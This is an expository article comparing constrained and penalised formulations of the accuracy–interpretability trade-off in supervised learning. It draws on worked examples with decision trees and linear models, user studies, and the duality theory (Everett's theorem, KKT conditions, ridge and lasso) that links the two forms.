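# The accuracy–interpretability trade-off in supervised learning: constrained and penalised formulations compared

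## Risk, interpretability and the two ways to trade them

The accuracy–interpretability trade-off is the relation, in machine learning, between how well a model predicts and how easily people can understand how it works. It matters most where a prediction affects someone's life. A hospital that ranks patients by their chance of a stroke wants few errors, but its doctors also want to see why a given patient ranks high. These goals can conflict because a model with more parts can fit more complicated patterns but is harder to read. There are two standard ways to specify the balance between them. The constrained formulation sets a limit on the model's complexity and seeks the most accurate model within that limit. The penalised formulation adds a penalty for complexity to the model's error and seeks the model with the lowest total.

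### Predicting from examples

In supervised learning, an algorithm uses examples with known answers to produce a rule for predicting the answer in new cases. Each example pairs some features, x, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, with a label, y, such as whether that patient had a stroke in the following year. The rule is the model, f, and f(x) is its prediction. The algorithm searches for f within a limited class of models, F, such as all linear formulas in ten features.

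A loss function ℓ scores a single prediction. For yes/no questions the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and for quantities such as prices it is often the squared difference. The *risk* of a model is its expected loss on new data:

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

Here E stands for the average over the whole population that new cases (X, Y) come from. With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is simply the probability of an error, and accuracy is one minus the risk. Nobody can compute it exactly, since nobody has the whole population. What an algorithm can compute is the *empirical risk*, the average loss on the n examples of its training data:

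Rₙ(f) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A model's empirical risk can be far from its risk. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give the example of a rule that prices a house by looking up the most similar house in a database of past sales. For a house already in the database, the rule returns the exact sale price, so its empirical risk is zero, but this doesn't show how well it will price a house still on the market. A model *overfits* when it fits accidents of the training data in this way and does worse on new cases. To detect overfitting, analysts keep some examples out of training as test data and use the average loss on them to estimate the risk. The estimate is only as good as the match between the test data and the cases the model will later be used on, and Rudin and Carlson note that in practice this match is almost never perfect.

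### Putting a number on interpretability

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define a black box as a formula that is either too complicated for any human to understand or proprietary. Large neural networks are the usual example of the first kind. An interpretable model, by their definition, obeys constraints that make its reasoning easier to understand, and the right constraints differ between fields.

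Trading interpretability against risk requires a numerical measure of interpretability. An *interpretability loss*, Ω(f), is lower when the model f is considered easier to understand. There is no agreed way to choose Ω, but the common choices are simple to define.

For a linear model, a weighted sum of features, the usual choice is the number of nonzero coefficients. Bersimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, work through a toy problem in which the task is to estimate a child's age from height and weight, both standardised. The best formula is

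age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

with a mean squared error of 0.25 and an interpretability loss of 2. It is an awkward formula to explain, because of two children of the same height it makes the heavier one younger. Height and weight have a correlation of 0.9, however, so height can do most of the work alone. From the figures in the example one can calculate that the best formula using only height multiplies it by about 1.27 and has an error of about 0.42. A formula that ignores both features has an error of 2.04. Going from no features to one buys a great deal here, and going from one to two buys little.

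People usually measure the interpretability of a *decision tree* by counting its leaves. Each branch node in the tree checks one condition, and each path ends at a leaf. The leaf holds a prediction, normally the most common label among the training examples that reach it. Rudin and Carlson show a tree that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts yes for anyone with more than three prior crimes. Among the rest, it predicts no for anyone aged 26 or over, and for younger people it checks the number of priors and any juvenile record. A reader can trace any single case by hand. People count leaves because each one adds a route to learn.

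The last example needs a different kind of model. A *predict-or-defer model* joins an interpretable model to a black box. Every input goes first to the interpretable model, which either makes a prediction or passes the input on to the black box. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, built such models on the hypothesis that a black box with the best overall accuracy need not be the best everywhere, so that a simple model could take over part of the data at little or no loss. In the notation of Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, the interpretable model f has three possible outputs for a yes/no question: 0, 1 and ⊥, where ⊥ means "defer to the black box b". The natural interpretability loss is then the *uncoverage*, the share of inputs passed on:

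U(f) = P( f(X) = ⊥ )

The remaining share is the *coverage*. Wang and Lin call it "transparency", as do Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*. At an uncoverage of 0 the interpretable model makes every prediction, and at 1 the black box does. When the interpretable part is a decision tree, some of its leaves are labelled "defer" instead of giving a prediction. A reader who follows a case to such a leaf can see why it went to the black box, but not why the black box made the prediction it did.

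### The frontier

Suppose that a class contained only five decision trees, with these invented values:

| Model | Leaves | Risk | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.30 | yes |
| B | 4 | 0.22 | yes |
| C | 6 | 0.24 | no |
| D | 8 | 0.20 | yes |
| E | 12 | 0.12 | yes |

Model C has more leaves than B and makes more errors, so there is no reason to choose it if only leaves and errors matter. In this case, B is said to *dominate* C. The other four models form the *frontier*, where switching from one model to another reduces either risk or the number of leaves only by increasing the other. Bertsimas and colleagues call this the Pareto front, and Wang and Lin speak of efficient frontiers.

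Dominated models also occur in practice. Rudin and colleagues compare two trees for a small benchmark dataset called Monk 2. CART, a classic algorithm that adds one split at a time without revising earlier ones, produced a tree with 16 leaves and a test accuracy of 69.44%. GOSDT, a newer algorithm that optimises the whole tree at once, produced one with 9 leaves and a test accuracy of 73.15%. The CART tree was not on the frontier, but anyone who had only that tree might have concluded that a smaller one would be less accurate.

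### A limit or a price

The frontier shows the available trade-offs between risk and interpretability. A user can choose one by treating interpretability as either a constraint or a penalty.

| | Constrained form | Penalised form |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | minimise R(f) over f ∈ F, subject to Ω(f) ≤ t | minimise R(f) + λ · Ω(f) over f ∈ F |
| What the user sets | the budget, t ≥ 0 | the weight, λ ≥ 0 |
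| Role of interpretability | a hard limit | a cost that lower risk can outweigh |

In both columns, f is a model, F is the class that the algorithm searches, R(f) is the risk and Ω(f) is the interpretability loss. In practice, an algorithm must use the empirical risk Rₙ(f) in place of R(f). When Ω is a share of the population, as uncoverage is, the algorithm uses the share in the training data. The *budget* t is the largest interpretability loss that the model may have, in the units of Ω, such as four leaves or 20% of inputs deferred. The *weight* λ is the reduction in risk needed to offset one more unit of interpretability loss. If Ω counts leaves and λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it removes more than one error per hundred cases.

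With the five trees above, a budget of five leaves rules out C, D and E and returns B, the more accurate of the remaining two. A weight of 0.02 also returns B, whose total is 0.22 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.30, compared with 0.34 for A and 0.36 for both D and E. At a weight of zero, there is no penalty for complexity and the penalised form returns E. A large enough weight returns A. A small budget, like a large weight, favours simple models.

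Both forms are in current use, sometimes within one problem. Bertsimas and colleagues write the trade-off as a constraint and propose solving it for every budget, which traces the frontier. Rudin and Carlson use the penalised form for optimal trees, where the objective is the tree's error rate plus a constant times its number of leaves. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) combines the two. Qualities that a user requires restrict the set of permitted models, and qualities that the user would give up for enough accuracy go into a penalty. The general formula of Rudin and colleagues also allows both a penalty and a constraint. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) limits the models without measuring their interpretability. It treats interpretability as an unspecified constraint on learning and asks what follows from constraining the learner.

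The main advantage of the constrained form is that it guarantees the limit. A clinician who has to memorise a scoring rule can remember only so much, and a model slightly over that limit is of no use. Ferry and colleagues make a similar case for predict-or-defer models. Earlier training methods relied on randomised local search and did not consistently give users the coverage they wanted, so they built algorithms that take a required coverage as a hard constraint. The penalised form gives no such assurance in advance. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) starts with interpretability as a set of exact constraints and then moves them into the objective, each with its own weight, but cautions that this encourages the desired properties without guaranteeing them. The advantage of the penalised form is mostly computational, since Schwartz and colleagues observe that it is often easier to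 solve.

The penalised form has the same formula as *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for complexity to the empirical risk so that the model does not overfit, but its purpose is different. Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020) draw this distinction for their own penalty in *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*. The penalty measures how uncertain a particular user would be about the model's predictions. They add it to make the model explainable to that user, and it may help or hurt accuracy depending on the user.

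### Primal and dual

Readers who move between papers will run into a clash of names. Optimisation texts call the constrained problem the *primal*. Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, then build the *dual* from it in two steps. In the notation used here, with the empirical risk as the objective, they first fix a weight λ and define

g(λ) = the minimum over f ∈ F of Rₙ(f) + λ · (Ω(f) − t)

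For any λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is a lower bound on the best empirical risk attainable within the budget. The dual problem is to find the weight λ that maximises this bound. Because the term −λt is the same for every model, the model that attains g(λ) is also the solution of the penalised form at that weight. In this standard usage, the penalised form at one fixed weight is therefore the inner step of the dual problem, rather than the primal or the dual itself.

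Zhang and colleagues use the terms differently, calling the penalised form the primal and the constrained form the dual. When they say that the primal may be more convenient to compute, they are therefore favouring the penalty. Schwartz and colleagues avoid the confusion by calling the penalised form the Lagrangian problem and the other the constrained problem. Papers also differ in their symbols, writing the weight as λ or C and the budget as t, ℓ or η.

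### Two questions

The constrained and penalised forms do not always return the same models, as the five trees above show. A budget of eight leaves returns D, but no penalty weight does, because the weight would have to be below 0.005 for D to beat B and above 0.02 for D to beat E. A user who only varies the weight would never see D, or learn from the output that it exists. How often this happens and how much accuracy it can lose matter to anyone who picks the penalised form because it is easier to solve.

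The *cost of interpretability* is the test risk of the best model found within the budget minus that of the best model found without one. If the values in the table were test results, this cost for a budget of four leaves would be 0.22 − 0.12 = 0.10, or ten extra errors per hundred cases. On real data it could be positive, zero or negative, and researchers disagree about what to expect. Wang and Lin hold that interpretable models are more often than not less accurate than black boxes on complicated tasks. Rudin and colleagues reply that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off, and that people who understand a model find faults in the data and end up with better accuracy. They do grant that accuracy almost always suffers as models become extremely small. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a small model is the same thing as an interpretable one, which depends on the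 choice of Ω.

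## How interpretability is turned into a number

Both forms of the problem need an interpretability loss, Ω. The constrained form uses Ω only to separate models that are simple enough from models that are not, so Ω only has to rank models correctly. The penalised form adds the same penalty for every extra unit of Ω, so the distances between values matter too. Suppose an analyst replaces a tree's leaf count with a loss that doubles with every leaf: 4 for two leaves, 16 for four, 256 for eight. Any limit on leaves has an exact equivalent in the new loss, so the constrained form returns the same trees as before. The penalised form may not. Among the five invented trees above, no weight on the leaf count returns tree D, but a weight of 0.00005 on the doubling loss does. Zhang and colleagues treat such a change of scale as merely relabelling the weight and the budget, which is right for the budget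 but not in general for the weight.

### Counting parts

Ω usually counts the parts of a model, such as the coefficients of a linear model or the leaves of a tree. Bertsimas and colleagues justify this by pointing out that people normally introduce a linear model one coefficient at a time and read a tree node by node from the root, so the count is roughly the length of the explanation. Counting is also practical because two analysts looking at the same model will get the same number.

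However, counts from different kinds of model, such as five coefficients and five leaves, are hard to compare because they measure different things. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, finds that people come to understand linear models and decision trees in different ways. In a linear model, a change in one feature has the same effect everywhere, so someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them. A tree's prediction in one region implies nothing about its prediction in the next, so the reader has to start from the whole partition and work down.

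This becomes a practical problem for methods that mix the two. Multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) build a prediction formula from straight-line pieces joined at chosen points, so they resemble both a linear model and a tree. The criterion that selects the final formula penalises both the number of variables and the number of splits. Räz points out that no theory justifies any particular balance between the two penalties, so the analyst makes a pragmatic choice.

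Even within one kind of model, a count of parts can mislead. Linear models often need specially constructed features to match the accuracy of more complex models, and a coefficient on an obscure composite index adds as much to the count as a coefficient on age. Bertsimas and colleagues give an example with two trees that classify 50 iris flowers into two species by petal length and width. Both trees have three splits and a depth of two, so they tie on any count of parts, and both misclassify two flowers. The first split separates the species fairly well in one tree, but in the other it leaves many errors for the later splits to correct, which a person who knows irises may find odd.

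Counting a model's parts is still better than judging interpretability by model class. A tree that can grow without limit can fit any finite dataset perfectly, and Räz concludes that only small trees are interpretable.

### Measuring the route to a model

To break ties like the one between the iris trees, Bertsimas and colleagues measure how a reader could build up the model. An *interpretable step* is a change small enough to take in at once. The analyst decides which changes qualify. For a linear model, a step might change one coefficient, and for a tree, it might split one leaf into two. An *interpretable path* is a sequence of these steps from the simplest model, f₀, through f₁, f₂, … to the finished model. Here f₀ is a linear model with every coefficient at zero, or a tree with no splits.

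One possible interpretability loss is the number of steps in the shortest path to the model. It generalises familiar counts, since it equals the number of nonzero coefficients for linear models and, for trees, the number of splits, which is one less than the number of leaves.

In the example of the child's age, a reader can reach the most accurate formula in two steps starting with either feature, so the number of steps does not distinguish between these two routes. The table adds a "greedy" route, which picks the most accurate formula available at each step and does not revise it later. Its coefficients can be calculated from the figures in the example.

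| Route | Formula after one step | Error | Formula after two steps | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height first | 2.12 × height | 1.13 | 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight | 0.25 |
| Weight first | −0.94 × weight | 4.74 | 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight | 0.25 |
| Greedy | 1.27 × height | 0.42 | 1.27 × height − 0.18 × weight | 0.39 |

The weight-first route starts with −0.94 × weight alone, which gives an error of 4.74, compared with 2.04 for ignoring both features. Heavier children tend to be older, but this term predicts a lower age for them. Because the features are standardised, leaving out one term of the best formula adds the square of its coefficient to the error. Leaving out weight adds 0.94², or 0.88, to the final 0.25, and leaving out height adds 2.12², or 4.49. The weight-first and height-first routes both take two steps, so a loss that counts steps cannot distinguish them. The greedy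 route starts with a much lower error than either but ends with a higher one, and Bertsimas and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether that makes it more interpretable.

Their general measure adds up the errors along the way:

Ω_γ(f) = the minimum, over all paths to f, of γ·Rₙ(f₁) + γ²·Rₙ(f₂) + … + γᴷ·Rₙ(f_K)

Here K is the number of steps in the path and γ is a positive number that the user chooses. When γ is very large, the measure ranks models by their number of steps, fewest first, and uses the errors only to break ties. When γ is very small, the first steps matter most and the greedy route scores best. At γ = 1 every step matters equally. The height-first route then scores 1.13 + 0.25 = 1.38, and the weight-first route scores 4.99. A three-step route scores about 1.28, which is better than both. It starts with 1.70 × height, subtracts 0.94 × weight, then raises the height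 coefficient from 1.70 to 2.12. The greedy formula scores about 0.8, so on this measure it is clearly more interpretable than the most accurate formula, although both have two coefficients. In the iris example, the tree with the sensible first split scores 9, the lowest value for any tree with two errors and a depth of two or less.

The measure has its own drawbacks. It depends on the data as well as the model, so the same tree can have a different interpretability loss on data from another hospital. It also includes the finished model's error, so a plot of error against Ω_γ partly plots error against itself. A step that makes no sense to a reader adds to the loss only if it also predicts badly.

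### Measuring one user's uncertainty

Counts and paths assign a model the same value for every user, but a model that is clear to a dermatologist may be opaque to a patient. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure explainability for a particular user. They attach to each example a *user signal*, u, which records how that user sees it. The signal could be a survey answer, a brain measurement, or a note of whether a message contains a word the user finds offensive. A model is explainable to this user if someone who knows u can largely predict its output.

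The measure of predictability comes from information theory. The *entropy* of an uncertain outcome is

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, an outcome with a 90% chance has about 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none. *Conditional entropy* is the average entropy that remains once the signal is known. Suppose that half of all tweets contain a word from a moderator's list, and that a classifier flags 90% of those tweets and 10% of the others. It flags half of all tweets, so before looking for the word the moderator faces 1 bit of uncertainty about its output. After looking, 0.47 bits remain. Zhang and colleagues use an estimate of this quantity as Ω, and for linear regression they replace it with the variance that the signal leaves unexplained.

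Conditional entropy measures how well a user can anticipate the predictions, regardless of the model's form. A neural network that flagged exactly the tweets on the moderator's list would have a conditional entropy of zero, as would a one-split tree or a classifier that flagged every tweet.

Zhang and colleagues tried the constrained version on a public collection of tweets that people had rated as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The task was to predict whether most raters had found a tweet inappropriate, meaning either hateful or offensive. The user signal was whether a tweet contained any of the five words most frequent in the inappropriate tweets, so it came from word counts and not from an actual user. The algorithm builds a tree whose root tests the signal. Each further yes/no test adds at most one bit of uncertainty, so with a budget of 2 bits the algorithm allowed at most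 two more tests on any path. Trained on about 90% of the tweets, the tree classified 92.9% of the rest correctly.

The 2-bit limit on conditional entropy excludes no classifier for this task, not even a black box, because a yes/no prediction can never have more than 1 bit of entropy. The cap on depth restricted the tree instead, and that is a size limit like those discussed above.

The accuracy of 0.929 does not show how much accuracy was lost to explainability either, because Zhang and colleagues report no model trained without a budget for comparison. They also do not report the share of tweets that were inappropriate, which is the accuracy of a rule that flags every tweet.

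### A yes-or-no judgement

Some requirements are either met or not, and counting a model's parts would not capture them. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, mentions the demand for reliable confidence intervals around medical predictions. Statisticians have firmer methods for producing these intervals with linear and logistic models than with deep neural networks, so a hospital that insists on them may in practice have to choose one of the simpler models.

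Fazelpour describes interpretability in general as a restriction that some models in the class F satisfy and others do not. A model counts as accurate if its empirical risk is within some small margin of the lowest in F. Requiring interpretability raises the lowest achievable risk by no more than that margin if at least one accurate model is also interpretable, and by more otherwise.

The constrained form can use such a pass-or-fail judgement directly. To use it in the penalised form, an analyst can set Ω to 0 for models that pass and 1 for models that fail. The weight is then a fixed amount added to the risk of every failing model. If the best passing model has a risk of 0.15 and the best model overall has a risk of 0.12, the penalised form selects the passing model at any weight above 0.03 and the failing model at any weight below it. No weight selects a model with a risk in between, so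 changing the weight cannot trade accuracy for interpretability gradually.

Another reason Räz prefers a graded notion is that a yes-or-no notion would force people to say exactly how small a "small" tree is. A cut-off at ten leaves separates trees with ten and eleven leaves but treats trees with two and ten as equals. A regulator may still need a cut-off like this, but setting one means choosing a point on some underlying scale.

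### Whether people understand low-scoring models better

A number for interpretability is useful only if models with a low Ω help people in some way. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its output. The researchers chose models and apartments for which nearly all predictions, once rounded, were the same in every condition. Differences in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

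In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients came closest, by a wide margin (t = −12.06, p < 0.001), which supports the feature count as a measure of how easily people can anticipate a model. However, those who saw all eight coefficients of the larger model did worst, even compared with those who saw no coefficients.

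The smaller model did not bring the other expected benefits. Participants would have gained by following the model closely on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than they were, but those shown a two-feature model with visible coefficients followed it no more closely than those given an eight-feature model with hidden coefficients (p = 0.5). The researchers also included an invented 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-feature model adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000, so it valued this apartment at about $1.5 million, compared with about $0.8 million if it had one bathroom. Participants who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not (p = 0.003).

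The second experiment, with 750 people, repeated the first with prices closer to the American median and produced the same pattern. The next two were meant to explain it. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference in correcting its mistakes disappeared. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual layout. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference when there was one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

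The participants were laypeople working on a single task, and the researchers warn that experts in other fields might behave differently. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, raise further doubts about such studies, including one by Bell and colleagues on public policy. They object that the participants had little incentive to do well and no experience with the model, and that any confusion might fade with practice. The experiments are still good evidence against assuming that a model with fewer features will help with every task for which people want interpretability.

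Some studies instead ask people how explainable they find a model. For *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (2022), Herm, Heinrich and colleagues trained five types of model on two datasets, one simple and one complex, measured their performance and had end users rate each model's explainability. Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) had done a similar study with four datasets, covering low and high stakes. Both studies found a trade-off that varied with the situation and was much less gradual than the smooth curve common in the literature. That curve runs from accurate but opaque deep neural networks, through ensembles (combinations of many models), support vector machines and decision trees, to interpretable linear regression. Herm and colleagues note that earlier authors had drawn such curves from judgement, without testing them on users. In a doctoral dissertation,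 Herm describes the models as falling into three groups by explainability.

People's ratings of a model can differ from how they use it. In the first apartment experiment, participants given a model with two visible coefficients reported slightly more confidence in it than those given one with eight hidden coefficients, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but did not follow it more closely. In the second experiment, even confidence did not differ. Ratings are still relevant to the choice of scale for Ω. If users perceive only three levels of explainability, a smoothly rising penalty will often differ between models that seem equally explainable to them.

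### From a sloping frontier to a conflict of values

A frontier that slopes shows that, in a given class and on given data, models with a lower Ω have a higher risk. Many writers go further and conclude that people must give up accuracy if they want to understand the decisions that affect them. Fazelpour calls this the "direct correspondence" interpretation and finds it on both sides of the policy debate. Babic and colleagues would accept a less accurate model for allocating scarce medical resources, as the price of a fair procedure. London argues that accuracy should usually come first in medicine. They favour different values, but both treat a choice between models as a choice between values. Written out in full, the inference needs four premises:

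1. Every model that is interpretable enough has a higher risk than the best black box.
2. A lower Ω gives people more of what they want from interpretability, and a lower risk means fewer of the errors they care about.
3. The final decisions are as accurate as the model's predictions.
4. What is true on the test data will stay true while the model is in use.

It would follow that people must accept worse decisions in order to understand them. Fazelpour gives reasons to doubt each premise.

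Many different models often predict about equally well, and some of them may be interpretable, so nobody can assume in advance that every interpretable model is less accurate. Grote and Buchholz add that they know of no proof that the trade-off exists, whereas mathematicians have proved that certain definitions of fairness conflict. A defender of the trade-off can answer that no general proof is necessary, because if careful searches on a particular task keep finding that interpretable models are less accurate, that is reason enough to expect a trade-off on that task.

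The premise about measurement is weaker. Fazelpour recalls a health-care algorithm that used spending as a stand-in for medical need. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients, so a lower measured risk did not mean fewer of the errors that mattered. Stand-ins for interpretability can fail too. In one experiment that Fazelpour cites, people lost trust in predictions when they learned that the predictions came from a simple decision tree. The defender's best reply is that researchers should find a better measure, and that the frontier may slope just as much, or more, once Ω tracks what people need. This is a fair point, but it implies that we can learn little about values from a frontier drawn with an untested Ω.

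The third premise is plausible when a system acts alone, but many models only advise. Fazelpour argues that a doctor who understands when a model tends to fail can overrule it at the right moments, so a less accurate model could lead to more accurate decisions. Grote and Buchholz are cautious about whether experiments support this. The apartment studies don't support it. On ordinary apartments, participants did better with a model than without one, but they would have done better still by copying its answer, and seeing how it worked did not improve their estimates. However, Grote and Buchholz consider these studies too artificial to show that interpretability is useless, and the same objection applies when a defender of the trade-off relies on them. How experienced professionals would do is an open question.

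An update can raise a model's average accuracy yet introduce mistakes in cases where users had learned to rely on it. Fazelpour suggests that keeping the model consistent with users' expectations may lower its test accuracy but still lead to better decisions over time. One could object that these later gains are only predicted, while the less accurate model harms the patients it misdiagnoses this year.

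Even if all four premises hold, there may be no dilemma. Grote and Buchholz reserve "trade-off" for cases where two aims conflict and the choice between them is hard. Their counterexample is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Scientists treat its predictions as hypotheses to check by experiment, so for this purpose accuracy clearly matters more than interpretability, whatever the slope of the frontier.

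We can infer more safely from a measure of a model to how people will handle it when interpretability has one definite purpose and someone has tested the measure against that purpose. For example, field workers who apply a rule by hand have to be able to work out its answer, and people in the apartment experiments did this much better with two visible coefficients than with eight. If such a rule has to be short, a frontier of risk against the number of features is a reasonable guide to how much accuracy the workers lose.

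## When the two forms return the same models

Every model that the penalised form returns also solves the constrained form when the budget equals that model's interpretability loss. This holds for any class of models and any interpretability loss. The converse, that every solution of the constrained form also solves the penalised form at some weight, holds only under extra conditions, mainly that the risk and the interpretability loss are both convex.

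### From a weight to a budget

Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, proved the general result with a different application in mind, the division of limited resources among independent activities. Here the limited resource is the interpretability loss. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that f minimises R + λ · Ω over the class F for some λ ≥ 0, and let h be any model with Ω(h) ≤ Ω(f). Because f has the lowest total,

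R(f) + λ · Ω(f) ≤ R(h) + λ · Ω(h)

and therefore

R(f) ≤ R(h) + λ · (Ω(h) − Ω(f))

Since λ ≥ 0 and the bracket is at most zero, R(f) ≤ R(h). No model with an interpretability loss of at most Ω(f) has a lower risk than f, so f solves the constrained form with the budget t = Ω(f).

The proof uses no calculus and assumes nothing about the shape of R or Ω, so Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, state the theorem for arbitrary functions on an arbitrary set. The theorem covers trees as well as linear models, and it also holds for the empirical risk, as long as both forms use it. If an imperfect solver returns an f whose total is within 0.01 of the lowest possible, the same steps show that the risk of f is within 0.01 of the best for that budget.

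Among the five invented trees, a weight of 0.02 selected tree B, which has four leaves and a risk of 0.22. By Everett's theorem, no tree with four leaves or fewer has a lower risk. The theorem does not guarantee that B is also the best choice within five leaves. If the class also contained a five-leaf tree with a risk of 0.21, that tree would be the best choice within five leaves, but the same weight would still select B because B's total is 0.30 and the larger tree's would be 0.31.

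Everett described the method as "fail-safe". It may not find a solution for the user's chosen budget, but any solution it finds is a true one.

### From a budget to a weight

Now suppose that the user starts with a budget t and wants a weight that leads to the same model. The function to study is the *Lagrangian*, which the dual problem minimises over f:

L(f, λ) = R(f) + λ · (Ω(f) − t)

A model f and a weight λ match the budget if they meet four conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

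1. The model is within the budget: Ω(f) ≤ t.
2. The weight is not negative: λ ≥ 0.
3. The model minimises L(f, λ) over F, so it solves the penalised form at λ.
4. Either the model uses the whole budget or the weight is zero: λ · (Ω(f) − t) = 0.

Any pair that meets them gives a solution of the constrained form. For every model h within the budget,

R(f) = L(f, λ) ≤ L(h, λ) ≤ R(h)

The equality follows from condition 4 and the first inequality from condition 3. The second inequality holds because h is within the budget, so the term that L adds to its risk is zero or negative. This argument does not require convexity either, although convexity matters for whether a suitable λ exists.

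Suppose a list of coefficients, w, describes each model. A function of w is *convex* if its value at any weighted average of two lists is at most the same weighted average of its values at the two lists. The squared error of a linear model is convex in its coefficients, and so is the sum of their absolute values. Let φ(t) be the lowest risk of any model within the budget t. Fest, Heikkilä and colleagues (2022), in *On a fixed-point continuation method for a convex optimization problem*, prove that if the risk R and the interpretability loss Ω are both convex, then φ is convex and never increases with t. For example, averaging the coefficients of the best models for budgets of 2 and 4 gives a model with an interpretability loss of at most 3 and a risk no higher than the average of their risks. The best model for a budget of 3 has the same risk or lower, so the curve cannot rise above the straight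 line between two of its points. The argument fails for decision trees because two trees have no midpoint.

At any point on a convex curve, some straight line touches the curve and never rises above it. If this line has slope −λ, all the points on it have the same total R + λ · Ω. Every model lies on or above the curve, and therefore on or above the line, so no model has a lower total than the constrained solution at that point. The constrained solution therefore also solves the penalised form with weight λ.

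The curve ends at the smallest budget that any model can meet, and the only line that touches it there may be vertical. A vertical line has no finite slope, so no weight corresponds to it. *Slater's condition* rules this out by requiring at least one model whose interpretability loss is strictly below the budget. With this condition, TTIC's convex optimisation lecture notes, *Lagrange Multipliers and KKT* (2026), prove the converse, that if R and Ω are convex and the lowest risk is finite, every solution of the constrained form has a weight that meets the four conditions.

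Two of TTIC's examples show what can happen without it. The first is to minimise x subject to x² ≤ 0, which only x = 0 satisfies. In the penalised form, x + λx² is lowest at x = −1/(2λ), which approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it. The second is to minimise e^(−x) subject to x²/y ≤ 0, where y must be positive. The constraint again forces x = 0, so the best value is 1. In the penalised form, a large x and a far larger y make both e^(−x) and the penalty as small as one likes at any weight, so the best lower bound from any weight is 0. The *duality gap*, the best value of the constrained problem minus this bound, is 1.

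Even under all these conditions, the two forms may not return exactly the same set of models. *Non-Sparse Regularization for Multiple Kernel Learning* (2010) overstates the match when it concludes that, given convexity, Slater's condition or a similar one, and a budget that limits the model, every solution of one form is a solution of the other. As a counterexample, let a model have one coefficient w between 0 and 1, a risk of 1 − w and an interpretability loss of w. A budget of 0.5 returns only w = 0.5. In the penalised form, every model has a total of 1 at λ = 1, so every model is a solution. At any other weight, the solution is w = 0 or w = 1. A program that reports one solution per weight may never show w = 0.5.

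The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) avoids such ties by assuming that each problem has a single solution. It proves that if the functions are continuous and the penalty grows without limit as the coefficients grow, the penalised solution changes continuously with the weight. The solution's interpretability loss therefore takes every value between that of the unpenalised model and the lowest possible, so each budget in that range has a matching weight.

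Where the two forms return the same models, choosing one over the other cannot change the accuracy of the best available model, on training data or on new cases. But the guarantee assumes convexity, so it covers few of the interpretability measures in use. Counts of leaves or of nonzero coefficients are not convex, and neither is the 0-or-1 loss.

### The weight as a slope

Fest and colleagues show that where the frontier is smooth, its slope at the chosen model is φ′(t) = −λ. With a weight of 0.5, a small increase in the budget lowers the risk by about half a unit per unit of added interpretability loss.

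For larger changes, the slope gives a bound. If the budget changes by u, which may be negative, Boyd and colleagues show that

φ(t + u) ≥ φ(t) − λu

The bound is most informative when λ is small, because a looser budget then cannot help much, and when λ is large, because a tighter budget is then sure to hurt. A small λ does not guarantee that tightening the budget will do little harm, because the curve may steepen quickly.

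### Ridge regression and the lasso

Ridge regression and the lasso are the standard cases in which the two forms return the same models. Both fit a linear model with squared error as the loss. *Ridge regression* uses the sum of the squared coefficients as Ω, and the *lasso* uses the sum of their absolute values.

For ridge regression, *Introduction to Machine Learning* proves the match by showing that the KKT conditions for the constrained form lead to the same equations as the penalised form, with λ as the multiplier. If height is the only feature in the earlier example of predicting a child's age, the penalised form gives it a coefficient of 1.27/(1 + λ). A budget of 1 on the squared coefficient limits the coefficient to 1, and the matching λ is 0.27. A budget of 0, which fails Slater's condition, forces the coefficient to 0, and no finite λ does that.

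The lasso behaves differently at zero. The table gives its solutions, calculated from the same example with both features. The budget is the sum of the absolute values of the two coefficients.

| λ | Matching budget | Formula for age | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 or more | 0 | 0 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 × height | 0.67 |
| 0.188 | 1.18 | 1.18 × height | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 2.06 | 1.62 × height − 0.44 × body weight | 0.30 |
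| 0 | 3.06 | 2.12 × height − 0.94 × body weight | 0.25 |

A budget of 0 fails Slater's condition here too, but a finite λ matches it, so the condition is sufficient without being necessary.

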